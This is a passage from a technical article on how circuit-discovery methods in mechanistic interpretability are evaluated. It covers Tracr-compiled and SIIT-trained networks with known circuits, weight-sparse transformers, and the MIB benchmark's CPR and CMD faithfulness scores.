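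A high score is also evidence that a program can save people work. ACDC follows the same procedure as the researchers who drew up the circuits, so if it finds much the same edges in minutes or hours, they no longer have to do that part by hand. But because the procedure is the same, the agreement is weaker evidence that the circuit is right. A program and a person who both patch one edge at a time will tend to miss the same things, such as a head whose backup takes over when the head is patched.

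A low score needs investigating before anyone blames the method. The Tracr failures came from the reference circuit, while the missing negative heads were a real weakness of the search. The scores alone were not enough to distinguish these cases, and someone who understood the circuit had to work out what had happened in each. A researcher studying a behaviour that nobody has explained yet has no reference circuit but still has to choose one threshold and one circuit, and an AUC calculated over every threshold doesn't help with that choice.

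## Networks built to contain a known circuit

Researchers who distrust published circuits can build a network around a circuit they have chosen, which should make the reference circuit correct by construction. So far, making such networks more like ordinary ones has also made it somewhat less certain that the reference circuit is correct.

### Compiling a program into weights

The most certain way to build a network with a known circuit is to write the circuit as a program and translate it directly into weights. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues designed a language for such programs, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), whose instructions roughly match what a transformer's components can do. A RASP variable holds one value per token position. Elementwise instructions change each value separately, as an MLP does. Two other instructions work together to move information between positions,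 as an attention head does. "Select" compares pairs of values to decide which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions. If a position reads from two others that hold 10 and 20, aggregate gives it 15.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers. Their main example is a program called frac_prevs, which computes at every position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

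```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "x a c x" this gives:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected | Output |
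|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

To compile a program, Tracr first converts it to a graph and lists every value each variable could take. It then turns each instruction into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts, and puts the parts in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Finally, it writes out the weights.

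The compiled frac_prevs network has two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The first MLP computes is_x. In the second attention layer, a head multiplies its matching scores by 100, so that the selected positions share its attention almost equally and the others get almost none. The head averages is_x with those weights to get frac_prevs, and the last MLP does nothing. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, twelve hold the input and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs, so a reader can follow the computation by reading their values.

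Conmy and colleagues used this network to test ACDC. Their resampling searches dropped the edge carrying the token positions that the program's second line needs.

Writing RASP is slow, because familiar algorithms often have to be written in an unfamiliar form. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to get language models to write the programs. With 20 examples in its prompt and five attempts per program, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 57 of 101 test programs correctly, compared with 96% of the same tasks in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand and released 121 programs along with the networks compiled from them. Most of the programs contain between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest has 43.

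### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. Tracr also gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and reserves them through all the layers, even where nothing uses them. Many researchers think that trained networks, by contrast, use superposition. They represent many more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions, by giving features overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm if most features are absent most of the time, but a single dimension no longer represents a single feature.

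Superposition makes trained networks hard to read, and a method can do well on compiled networks without being able to handle it. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, showed how much easier compiled weights are to read. They trained a model to recover the RASP program from the weights. The model reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of test cases and produced an equivalent one in more than 70%.

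RASP also leaves out some of what language models do. A RASP program maps its input to definite outputs, but components in a language model often just make some tokens slightly more or less likely. RASP therefore has no natural counterpart to the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to map the residual stream into fewer dimensions, penalising any change in the output or in the results of each layer. This shrank the frac_prevs network from 14 dimensions to about 6 with almost no loss of performance. The compressed network kept the variables necessary for the task mostly separate, dropped irrelevant tokens and stored the position information in overlapping directions.

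A compressed network that sorts numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as those of the compiled original. The cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The compiled network stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a quantity in a single dimension. Lindner and colleagues saw this as a setback, because even a little training had made their annotations inexact and therefore unreliable as an answer key.

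Thurnherr and Scheurer think compiled networks are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. They reason that any method that can interpret trained networks should also interpret these simpler ones. Lindner and colleagues likewise call success on compiled networks a minimum bar, but they acknowledge that some methods might depend on properties that only trained networks have. Such a method could fail on a compiled network and still be useful.

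### Training a network to follow a circuit

A more realistic option is to train a network by gradient descent and reward it for using the chosen circuit. Geiger and colleagues introduced a method for this, interchange intervention training (IIT), in 2022. The high-level model in IIT is an executable version of the circuit, such as a compiled Tracr network, and the low-level model is the transformer to be trained. Researchers decide in advance which of the transformer's components should carry out each node of the circuit, and these components are said to be aligned with the node.

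An interchange intervention is activation patching with a value from another input. The model runs on a base input $b$, but one node gets the value it would have on a source input $s$. IIT makes the same swap in both models and penalises the transformer if its output differs from the circuit's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^H, b, s, V^H),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\Big).$$

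$\mathcal{M}^H$ is the circuit, $\mathcal{M}^L$ is the transformer, $V^H$ is a node of the circuit, and $\Pi(V^H)$ is the set of components aligned with that node. $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output after the swap, and $\mathrm{Loss}$ measures the difference between the two outputs.

Suppose the base input to frac_prevs is "x a c x" and the source input is "a x x x". If the base's is_x values are replaced with the source's, the program averages the marks 0, 1, 1, 1 and outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The transformer must give the same output when the MLP aligned with is_x takes its value from the source. It can't do this just by learning the program's normal outputs, because the normal output for the base is different.

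Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, found a gap in this procedure. IIT swaps only aligned components, so the others can also take part in the computation. The paper illustrates this with a circuit that computes $3x+2$ and a transformer with three nodes, only one of them aligned. Suppose an unaligned node computes $3x$ and passes the result to the aligned node, which adds 2. For $x = 1$, the transformer correctly outputs 5. Swapping in the aligned node's output from a run with $x = 4$ makes both the transformer and the circuit output 14. The IIT loss is therefore zero, although the aligned node does only part of the work that the answer key assigns to it. Swapping the unaligned node instead also changes the transformer's output from 5 to 14, but a node outside the circuit should have no effect.

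Their stricter version, SIIT, adds this second kind of swap to the training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L, b, s, V^L)\Big).$$

Here $V^L$ is an unaligned component and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input. In the example, the loss compares 14 with 5, so training pushes the multiplication into the aligned node. A third term, the behaviour loss, rewards correct answers when there is no swap.

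An unaligned component can still contribute to the output without affecting the strictness loss if its contribution is the same on every input, because a swap then replaces that contribution with an identical one. The guarantee also covers only the kind of input in the training data.

### The InterpBench networks

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to make InterpBench, a set of 86 small semi-synthetic networks. Of these, 85 implement circuits that Tracr compiled from programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The tasks include frac_prevs, removing repeated tokens, flagging spam by keyword and checking whether numbers are prime.

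The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled versions usually have one or two. The extra heads leave some components outside the circuit, which a search should exclude. Each head in the circuit corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

The remaining network implements a simplified IOI circuit, with three steps in place of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found. A duplicate token step finds where a repeated name first appeared, an S-inhibition step passes that position on, and a name mover step raises the logits of all the other names. The network has six layers, and each step corresponds to a whole layer. It shows that SIIT can implement a circuit not written in RASP, but its reference circuit is much less detailed than the one in GPT-2 Small.

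### Whether the networks really contain their circuits

Gupta and colleagues evaluated the IOI network and 16 of the others, which they call the main ones. They trained each main network until it scored 100% on two measures with validation data: how often the network gives the same output as the circuit after a swap inside the circuit, and how often its answer stays the same after a swap outside it. They added the other 69 networks later, and nearly all of these score at least 99.9% on both measures.

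On separate test inputs, swapping a single component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer. The largest effect was in the frac_prevs network, where one such component changed 9% of the outputs. Networks trained with ordinary IIT did worse, and several of their components outside the circuit had large effects. Mean ablation of single components gave similar results to swapping.

The published IOI circuit looks much less distinct by this measure. When the team swapped single components of GPT-2 Small on IOI sentences, those in the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average and those outside it 0.9%. Some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside. These averages exclude the first MLP, which the published circuit does not cover and which changed the output 99.9% of the time.

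However, zero ablation (setting a component to zero) changed at least a few answers in eight of the 16 main networks when applied to some component outside the circuit. The effect was worst in a network that computes the fraction of open brackets so far minus the fraction of closed ones, where zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. In the spam network, zeroing components in the circuit changed no answers, while zeroing one outside it changed up to 10% of them.

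The gap in the strictness loss could explain much of this. If a component always adds the same amount to the output, swapping it or replacing it with its average has no effect, but setting it to zero removes that amount. Gupta and colleagues point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. They admit that the result may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", and that they do not understand what some of these components do.

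A harder test is to ablate everything outside the circuit at once. The team did this by replacing activations with their averages. The 14 networks that choose between categories kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy, and half of them stayed above 90%. The two networks that output a number did much worse. If an output counts as right when it is within 0.05 of the original output, the bracket network was right 53% of the time and the frac_prevs network was never right. At a tolerance of 0.25, the frac_prevs network reached 84%, but its answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large.

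Gupta and colleagues say that ablating so many components together can push any network into a state it would never normally reach. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Several components could each shift the output by less than 0.05, which the single swaps would miss, and together cause a large error. Some components could also compensate for each other, because training swapped only one unaligned component at a time in the main networks. For the 69 later networks, the team swapped a random half of the unaligned components together to discourage this. Researchers who score a method against the main networks should therefore treat the reference circuit as nearly complete, at least for the two networks that output numbers.

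### How realistic the networks are

For comparison, the team trained ordinary networks on the same tasks without training them to implement a particular circuit. For frac_prevs, the weights of the SIIT network have almost the same distribution as those of the ordinary one, with a KL divergence of 0.16, compared with 6.87 between the compiled and ordinary networks. The team also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network, ablated the parts it rejected at a range of thresholds, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks' accuracy was 0.80 for SIIT networks and 0.57 for compiled ones.

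These are good reasons to prefer SIIT networks to compiled ones, and the circuits in SIIT networks also tended to be harder for ACDC to recover. But the ordinary networks in this comparison are tiny and do only the task, so the result does not show that SIIT networks resemble language models. Networks trained with plain IIT matched the ordinary ones at least as well on both measures, even though their circuits were wrong, so realistic weights do not guarantee a correct answer key, and a test set needs both.

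### Comparing methods on 16 circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks and calculated an AUC for each, as Conmy and colleagues had done with their five circuits. Two of the methods were versions of Subnetwork Probing (SP), one choosing nodes and the other edges. This is how the others compared with ACDC:

| Method | p-value for the difference from ACDC | Effect size in ACDC's favour |
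|---|---|---|
| SP on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The effect size is the chance that ACDC's AUC on a randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's on a randomly chosen network, so 0.5 means no difference. The paper counts anything above 0.71 as large and anything below 0.56 as less than small.

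ACDC clearly beat the node version of SP. The 2023 comparison had left this open, partly because ACDC's lead depended on the metric and partly because five circuits were too few. Even if one method wins on all five, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired scores, cannot give a two-sided p-value below $2/2^5 = 0.0625$, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With 16 pairs the minimum is $2/2^{16}$, or about 0.00003. The p-values in the table fit this paired test, although Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired one.

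The p-value of 0.099 for EAP-IG against ACDC means only that 16 networks were not enough to show a difference, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. The edge version of SP did differ significantly from ACDC, but its effect size is even closer to 0.5 than EAP-IG's. In practice, ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP perform similarly, node SP does worse, and EAP does much worse.

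Adding circuits to a test set helps only if they differ from each other. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) checked 84 of the InterpBench networks that came from programs and kept 35. They dropped one because it was defective and 48 because they had the same circuit as a network they had kept. Judging by the task list, many of the duplicates seem to come from tasks such as squaring, cubing or taking the sine of each number. These are all elementwise operations, which Tracr can compile into a single MLP, so the networks have the same circuit even though they compute different things. Several of the 16 main tasks are also elementwise, such as checking whether each token has an odd or even length, so the comparison of methods may rest on fewer than 16 independent cases.

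Tan and colleagues needed different circuits to train a program that scores the edges of a new network. They trained it on 25 networks with known circuits and tested it on 16 others, keeping related circuits out of the test. Its median AUC was 0.946. Another method they adapted, which uses no reference circuits, got 0.950 on the same networks, so training on known circuits had no clear advantage.

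### Whether failure here predicts failure elsewhere

Gupta and colleagues admit that a method that scores well on InterpBench may not do as well on large models. The networks are very small, and each performs only one task, while a language model uses the same components for many. The search space is also smaller, with at most 1,520 edges per graph in Tan and colleagues' test set, compared with about 32,000 for GPT-2 Small. The ten InterpBench networks that Geng and colleagues used have reference circuits of 72 to 587 edges, so the circuit can make up a substantial part of the network.

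InterpBench nonetheless argues that its test set works as a "worst-case analysis", because a method that can't find the right circuit in such a simple network will not give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model. This would make the set useful for ruling methods out.

EAP's results are a problem for this argument. EAP did far worse than ACDC on InterpBench, but Syed and colleagues had found that it had the highest AUC on two of three published circuits. The way the InterpBench networks were trained may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100% on both swap measures. Unlike ACDC, EAP and SP use gradients, so these networks could put them at a disadvantage that they would not have on a language model.

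EAP-IG uses gradients and still did well, so small gradients do not make every gradient-based method fail. It averages several gradients, so it may detect changes that EAP misses. The scoring also differs in ways unrelated to gradients. SP on nodes gets credit for an edge whenever it chooses both ends, as in the 2023 test, and EAP used a different metric from ACDC.

A failure on InterpBench therefore counts against a method only if the cause would also be present in a language model, so the cause needs to be investigated. A method that misses a circuit because two components back each other up is likely to miss circuits in GPT-2 Small too, since that model has backup heads. If the method fails because the gradients are tiny, the failure may be a product of SIIT. InterpBench is unsuitable for some methods. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, which try to separate features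 in superposition, because they would learn little from networks with so few features.

### Several circuits in one network

Gupta and colleagues suggest making the networks more realistic by training each to implement many circuits. A follow-up project in 2024 took a first step by building networks in which several known circuits share an MLP but have separate attention heads. The tasks included checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated tokens, and an extra token at the start of the input indicated which task to do.

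The project aimed to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, in circuits whose function was known. It ended before anyone checked whether such neurons had appeared. If a sparse autoencoder fails to find the expected features in one of these networks, it is hard to tell whether the autoencoder is flawed or the training did not produce the intended circuit.

The same project reviewed the InterpBench networks that were public at the time. Some tasks did not work as intended, and others required only memorisation. The researchers considered five tasks the most robust, including frac_prevs and the bracket fractions. But the networks for these two tasks did worst when Gupta and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, so their answer keys are among the least certain in the set.

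### Networks trained to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code in a way that makes circuits easier to find, but they did not choose which circuits the models would contain. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

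Twenty simple tasks were written, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, as many parts of the model as possible were removed while keeping it good at the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Performance stayed intact when everything outside the circuit was ablated, but was severely damaged when only the circuit was ablated.

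One circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single weight. An early MLP has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, so that the model predicts the matching mark.

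Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The averaging step is essentially frac_prevs with brackets in place of "x", so at least one trained network has learned nearly the same program that people had compiled by hand. The average falls in a long list, so the model should fail there, and it does start closing nested lists with a single bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake.

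These circuits could be useful in a test set because they come from small but real language models, and Gao and colleagues have released the weights and the pruned circuits. But the circuits are not correct by construction. A program found them by pruning, and people then spent about a day on each of three that looked simple, removing leftover parts and working out what the rest did. The reference circuits may therefore contain errors, as other published circuits may, but the errors should be easier to find because the circuits have so few connections.

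*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. A single weight can still take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best models. The team also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. This suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in related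 ways, but it does not provide a reference circuit for the ordinary model.

Building a chosen circuit into a large language model would be a more direct solution, but recent work on built-in circuits has used small networks. Tan and colleagues write that they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Even small networks with known circuits are hard to make. Tan and colleagues applied InterpBench's training procedure to 30 more TracrBench programs and got eight usable networks. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

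## Scoring circuits without an answer key: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Nobody has a trustworthy circuit for how a model with billions of parameters answers a science question. To compare methods on such a model, researchers need a score that doesn't require knowing the correct circuit. They usually choose faithfulness, since it only compares a proposed circuit's output with the full network's output.

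In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which standardizes this test. Everyone uses the same tasks, networks, prompts, type of ablation and formula. Fixing these is useful in itself, because the IOI circuit's faithfulness can fall below 0% or rise above 100% depending on such choices.

### Tasks, networks and prompts

MIB has four tasks. Two of them, IOI and adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits, were already well studied. Mueller and colleagues picked the other two because hardly anyone had studied them, so good results there would suggest that methods have improved in general and not just on familiar tasks. Both consist of multiple-choice questions. In one, the prompt contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and the network only has to give the letter next to the right colour. The other uses the AI2 Reasoning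 Challenge (ARC), a collection of school science questions, such as how a tiger gets its stripes, that also require knowledge that isn't in the prompt. Easy and hard ARC questions get separate scores.

The four language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A circuit for a task the model can't do would mean little, so the benchmark covers only combinations of model and task where the model does well. It includes GPT-2 Small only for IOI, because the model answers just 6% of the colour questions and 3% of the science questions correctly. It leaves out Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 for arithmetic because they split numbers into single digits, so an answer can take several tokens. Eleven combinations remain.

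Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, which MIB calls counterfactuals. In one IOI prompt, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and the network must complete "Nick offered a nail to" with the right name. The version used to test circuits has "Bob offered" instead, so no name repeats and there is no longer a right answer. The arithmetic counterfactuals change the numbers, and the multiple-choice ones change the order of the answers or their labels. Mueller and colleagues fix these pairings because the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, replacing one name with a random one would test whether the network chooses the right name over a random name, which is different from testing whether it produces the right name.

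Researchers find circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set and try them on a public test set. For the official score, they upload their circuits, or an importance score for every edge, and the benchmark's software evaluates them on a private test set. The private IOI prompts use names, objects and sentence templates that the public ones don't. This prevents researchers from tuning a method to the test prompts, but they can still tune it to the four models and four tasks. The private set also has only 50 colour questions, compared with 1,000 IOI prompts.

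### Two scores from one curve

MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ as

$$f(\mathcal{C}, \mathcal{N}; m) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer that would be right for the counterfactual prompt. The empty circuit $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated, which is equivalent to running it on the counterfactual prompt. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 3, the empty circuit −1 and the proposed circuit 2. The faithfulness is then (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the proposed circuit recovers three quarters of the gap between the empty circuit and the full network.

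Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used faithfulness for two purposes without always distinguishing them. Some want to find the components that help the network do the task. Others want to find every component that affects the task, including those that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Leaving those heads out can push $f$ above 1, which is good for the first purpose but bad for the second.

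MIB therefore has two scores. Both cover a range of circuit sizes, so that a method doesn't gain or lose by its choice of threshold. If $k$ is the share of the network's edges that a circuit may keep and $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the method's circuit of that size, the scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and 0 is best. The software measures faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines.

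This example compares two invented methods at five circuit sizes. Method A adds the most helpful edges first, and method B first adds the edges with the largest effects, helpful or not.

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The area of each strip is its width times the average of its two heights. For A, the CPR is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.23. Its distances from 1 are 1, 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so its CMD is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.33. The same calculation gives B a CPR of 0.93 and a CMD of 0.07. A is better at finding parts that produce the right answer, while B is better at finding a circuit that behaves like the network.

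For this reason, Mueller and colleagues build two sets of circuits from each method's edge scores. For CPR they keep the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD the edges with the largest absolute scores. Exact edge patching, for example, gets a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small. One set of circuits could not get both results, because if its average faithfulness were 2.30, its average distance from 1 would be at least 1.30, not 0.02.

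Both scores give small circuits very little weight. The integrals run over the share of edges, so sizes between 20% and 100% make up four fifths of the range and sizes below 1% only a hundredth. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 1% and everything from 2% onwards, its CMD would still round to 0.01. In GPT-2 Small, 1% of the edges is more than the whole published Greater-Than circuit. A near-perfect CMD therefore doesn't show that a method can find a circuit small enough for a person to study.

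MIB also needs a common measure of circuit size, because some methods choose edges and others choose nodes or single neurons. It counts a whole node as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node as the same fraction of them. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and half of its output dimensions are in the circuit, it adds 100 to the circuit's size. Methods that choose nodes therefore can't produce circuits as sparse as those that choose edges.

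Neither score measures completeness, or whether a circuit contains everything relevant. Mueller and colleagues say there is no practical way to compute this without knowing the true circuit. One substitute is to ablate the circuit and see whether the rest of the network fails, but they distrust this test because removing only part of a circuit is often enough to break a behaviour.

### Which methods do best

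Mueller and colleagues compared the main methods from earlier tests with some newer ones. Exact edge patching measures the effect of patching each edge separately, which EAP and EAP-IG only estimate. Mueller and colleagues ran two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends the clean and corrupted prompts at the network's input, as Hanna and colleagues did, and a slower one that blends the activations at each layer. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask over all the edges together, much as Subnetwork Probing does. Information flow routes score an edge by how closely the output of one component resembles the input of the next, without any patching.

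The table gives CMD (lower is better) for some of the combinations. The last column gives the AUC (higher is better) on a network whose circuit is known.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Colours, Qwen | Hard ARC, Llama | AUC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
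| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Dashes mark combinations that Mueller and colleagues did not run. Exact patching would have taken more than a week on the larger models, and UGS needed more memory than they had.

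The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark paper concludes that the input version of EAP-IG does best overall. The evidence comes mostly from CPR, where the input version averages 1.56 over the 11 combinations, against 0.93 for plain EAP. On CMD the methods barely differ, averaging 0.07 for the input version, 0.08 for EAP and 0.09 for the activation version.

The scores are closest together on the familiar tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the most studied behaviour, five methods score 0.02 or 0.03. The best CMD is 0.03 or lower for every model tested on IOI or arithmetic, so a new method can barely improve on it. The science questions leave more room for improvement, since plain EAP has the best score on the hard ones at 0.18.

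CPR separates the methods more clearly, but it has no fixed maximum. EAP-IG's 3.20 on IOI in Gemma means that its circuits recover, on average, more than three times the full network's logit difference, and the highest possible score is unknown. Node-based methods also do better on CPR than Mueller and colleagues suggest when they describe them as weak on both scores. On the colour questions in Llama, a version of EAP-IG that scores neurons has a CPR of 1.87, while the edge-based input version has 1.05.

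Results on the private test set are mostly similar, except for CPR on the hard science questions. There, the input version of EAP-IG drops from 0.98 to 0.31, barely above the 0.25 that random circuits get, though its CMD stays at 0.22.

### Comparing behaviour with a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues wanted at least one test with an answer key, so they used the InterpBench procedure to train a network to contain a simplified IOI circuit. The network has six layers with four heads each.

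Exact edge patching has the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but on the known circuit it has the worst AUC, at 0.28, well below the 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons why exact patching doesn't always do best. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together.

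Neither reason explains the 0.28 very well. Too few examples would make the ranking noisy and pull the AUC towards the random baseline, but an AUC this low means the method systematically ranked true edges below false ones. EAP also scores each edge separately, and it got 0.73 even though it only approximates what exact patching measures. UGS considers many edges at once and did barely better than EAP, at 0.74. The cause may be how this network was trained or how the scores were turned into circuits, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

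Information flow routes show the opposite pattern. They match the input version of EAP-IG on the known circuit, with an AUC of 0.71, but their CMD on IOI in Llama is 0.83, which is worse than random.

Which ablation works better while searching for a circuit also depends on the metric. When EAP uses average activations instead of counterfactual ones, its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small worsens from 0.03 to 0.29, but its AUC on the known circuit improves slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual activations to do better on CMD, partly because the CMD test also ablates with them, so some of their advantage comes from matching the test.

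One network with one simplified circuit can't show how often behaviour scores and answer keys disagree. The comparison is also between different networks. Mueller and colleagues report no CMD for the network with the known circuit, so they don't show that any particular circuit was both faithful and wrong. The result is a reason to measure faithfulness and agreement with the answer key on the same networks.

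In 2026, Tan and colleagues computed AUC, CPR and CMD on 16 networks with known circuits. The program they had trained on known circuits did about as well on AUC as the version of Subnetwork Probing that chooses edges, and better than the version that chooses nodes. Both versions of Subnetwork Probing beat it on CPR and CMD. This fits how the methods are trained, since the program learns to recognise the edges of known circuits, while Subnetwork Probing learns to preserve a network's behaviour with few parts.

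Their results also depend on how they computed the AUC. EAP-IG had the highest median AUC when they used ten circuit sizes, as MIB does, but ACDC had the highest when they used every available threshold. Ten fixed sizes suit a large network better than a small one. In the smallest graph in their test set, which has 110 edges, the three smallest sizes each allow less than one edge.

A high AUC on these networks doesn't guarantee a good circuit of the right size either. The median true circuit contains 5.7% of the edges. Tan and colleagues' program had a median AUC of 0.946, but when they let it keep no more edges than the true circuit has, its median precision was 0.53 and its median recall was 0.46.

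### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Most built on EAP-IG.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several methods, reasoning that each is biased towards different components. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble starts edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask by gradient descent, from EAP-IG's scores. The learned mask shows how much an edge matters but not whether it helps or hurts, so they recover the sign separately. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

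They tested the ensembles on IOI in GPT-2 Small and on IOI and the colour questions in Qwen. On the private test set, the hybrid had an average CPR of 1.83, up from 1.59 for EAP-IG. Its average CMD was 0.03, the same as the listed EAP-IG baseline. Averaging methods helped to find circuits that perform well but did not visibly improve CMD, which was already close to its limit.

A team led by Nikankin worked on turning edge scores into circuits. EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some samples of prompts and a negative score on others, so they resampled the training data many times and discarded edges whose sign kept changing. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for helpful edges, and chose the edges by solving an optimisation problem instead of adding them greedily. Arad and colleagues single out this entry for its CMD scores, which are 0.04 or lower on IOI in all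 four models. But on the colour questions in Llama, its CMD is 0.45, far worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

Some gains in the published comparison are smaller than they look because Arad and colleagues list the new entries' private-set scores next to MIB's public-set scores for the older methods. For example, the Nikankin team's CPR of 1.71 on IOI in Qwen is higher than EAP-IG's public-set score of 1.63 but lower than its private-set score of 1.73.

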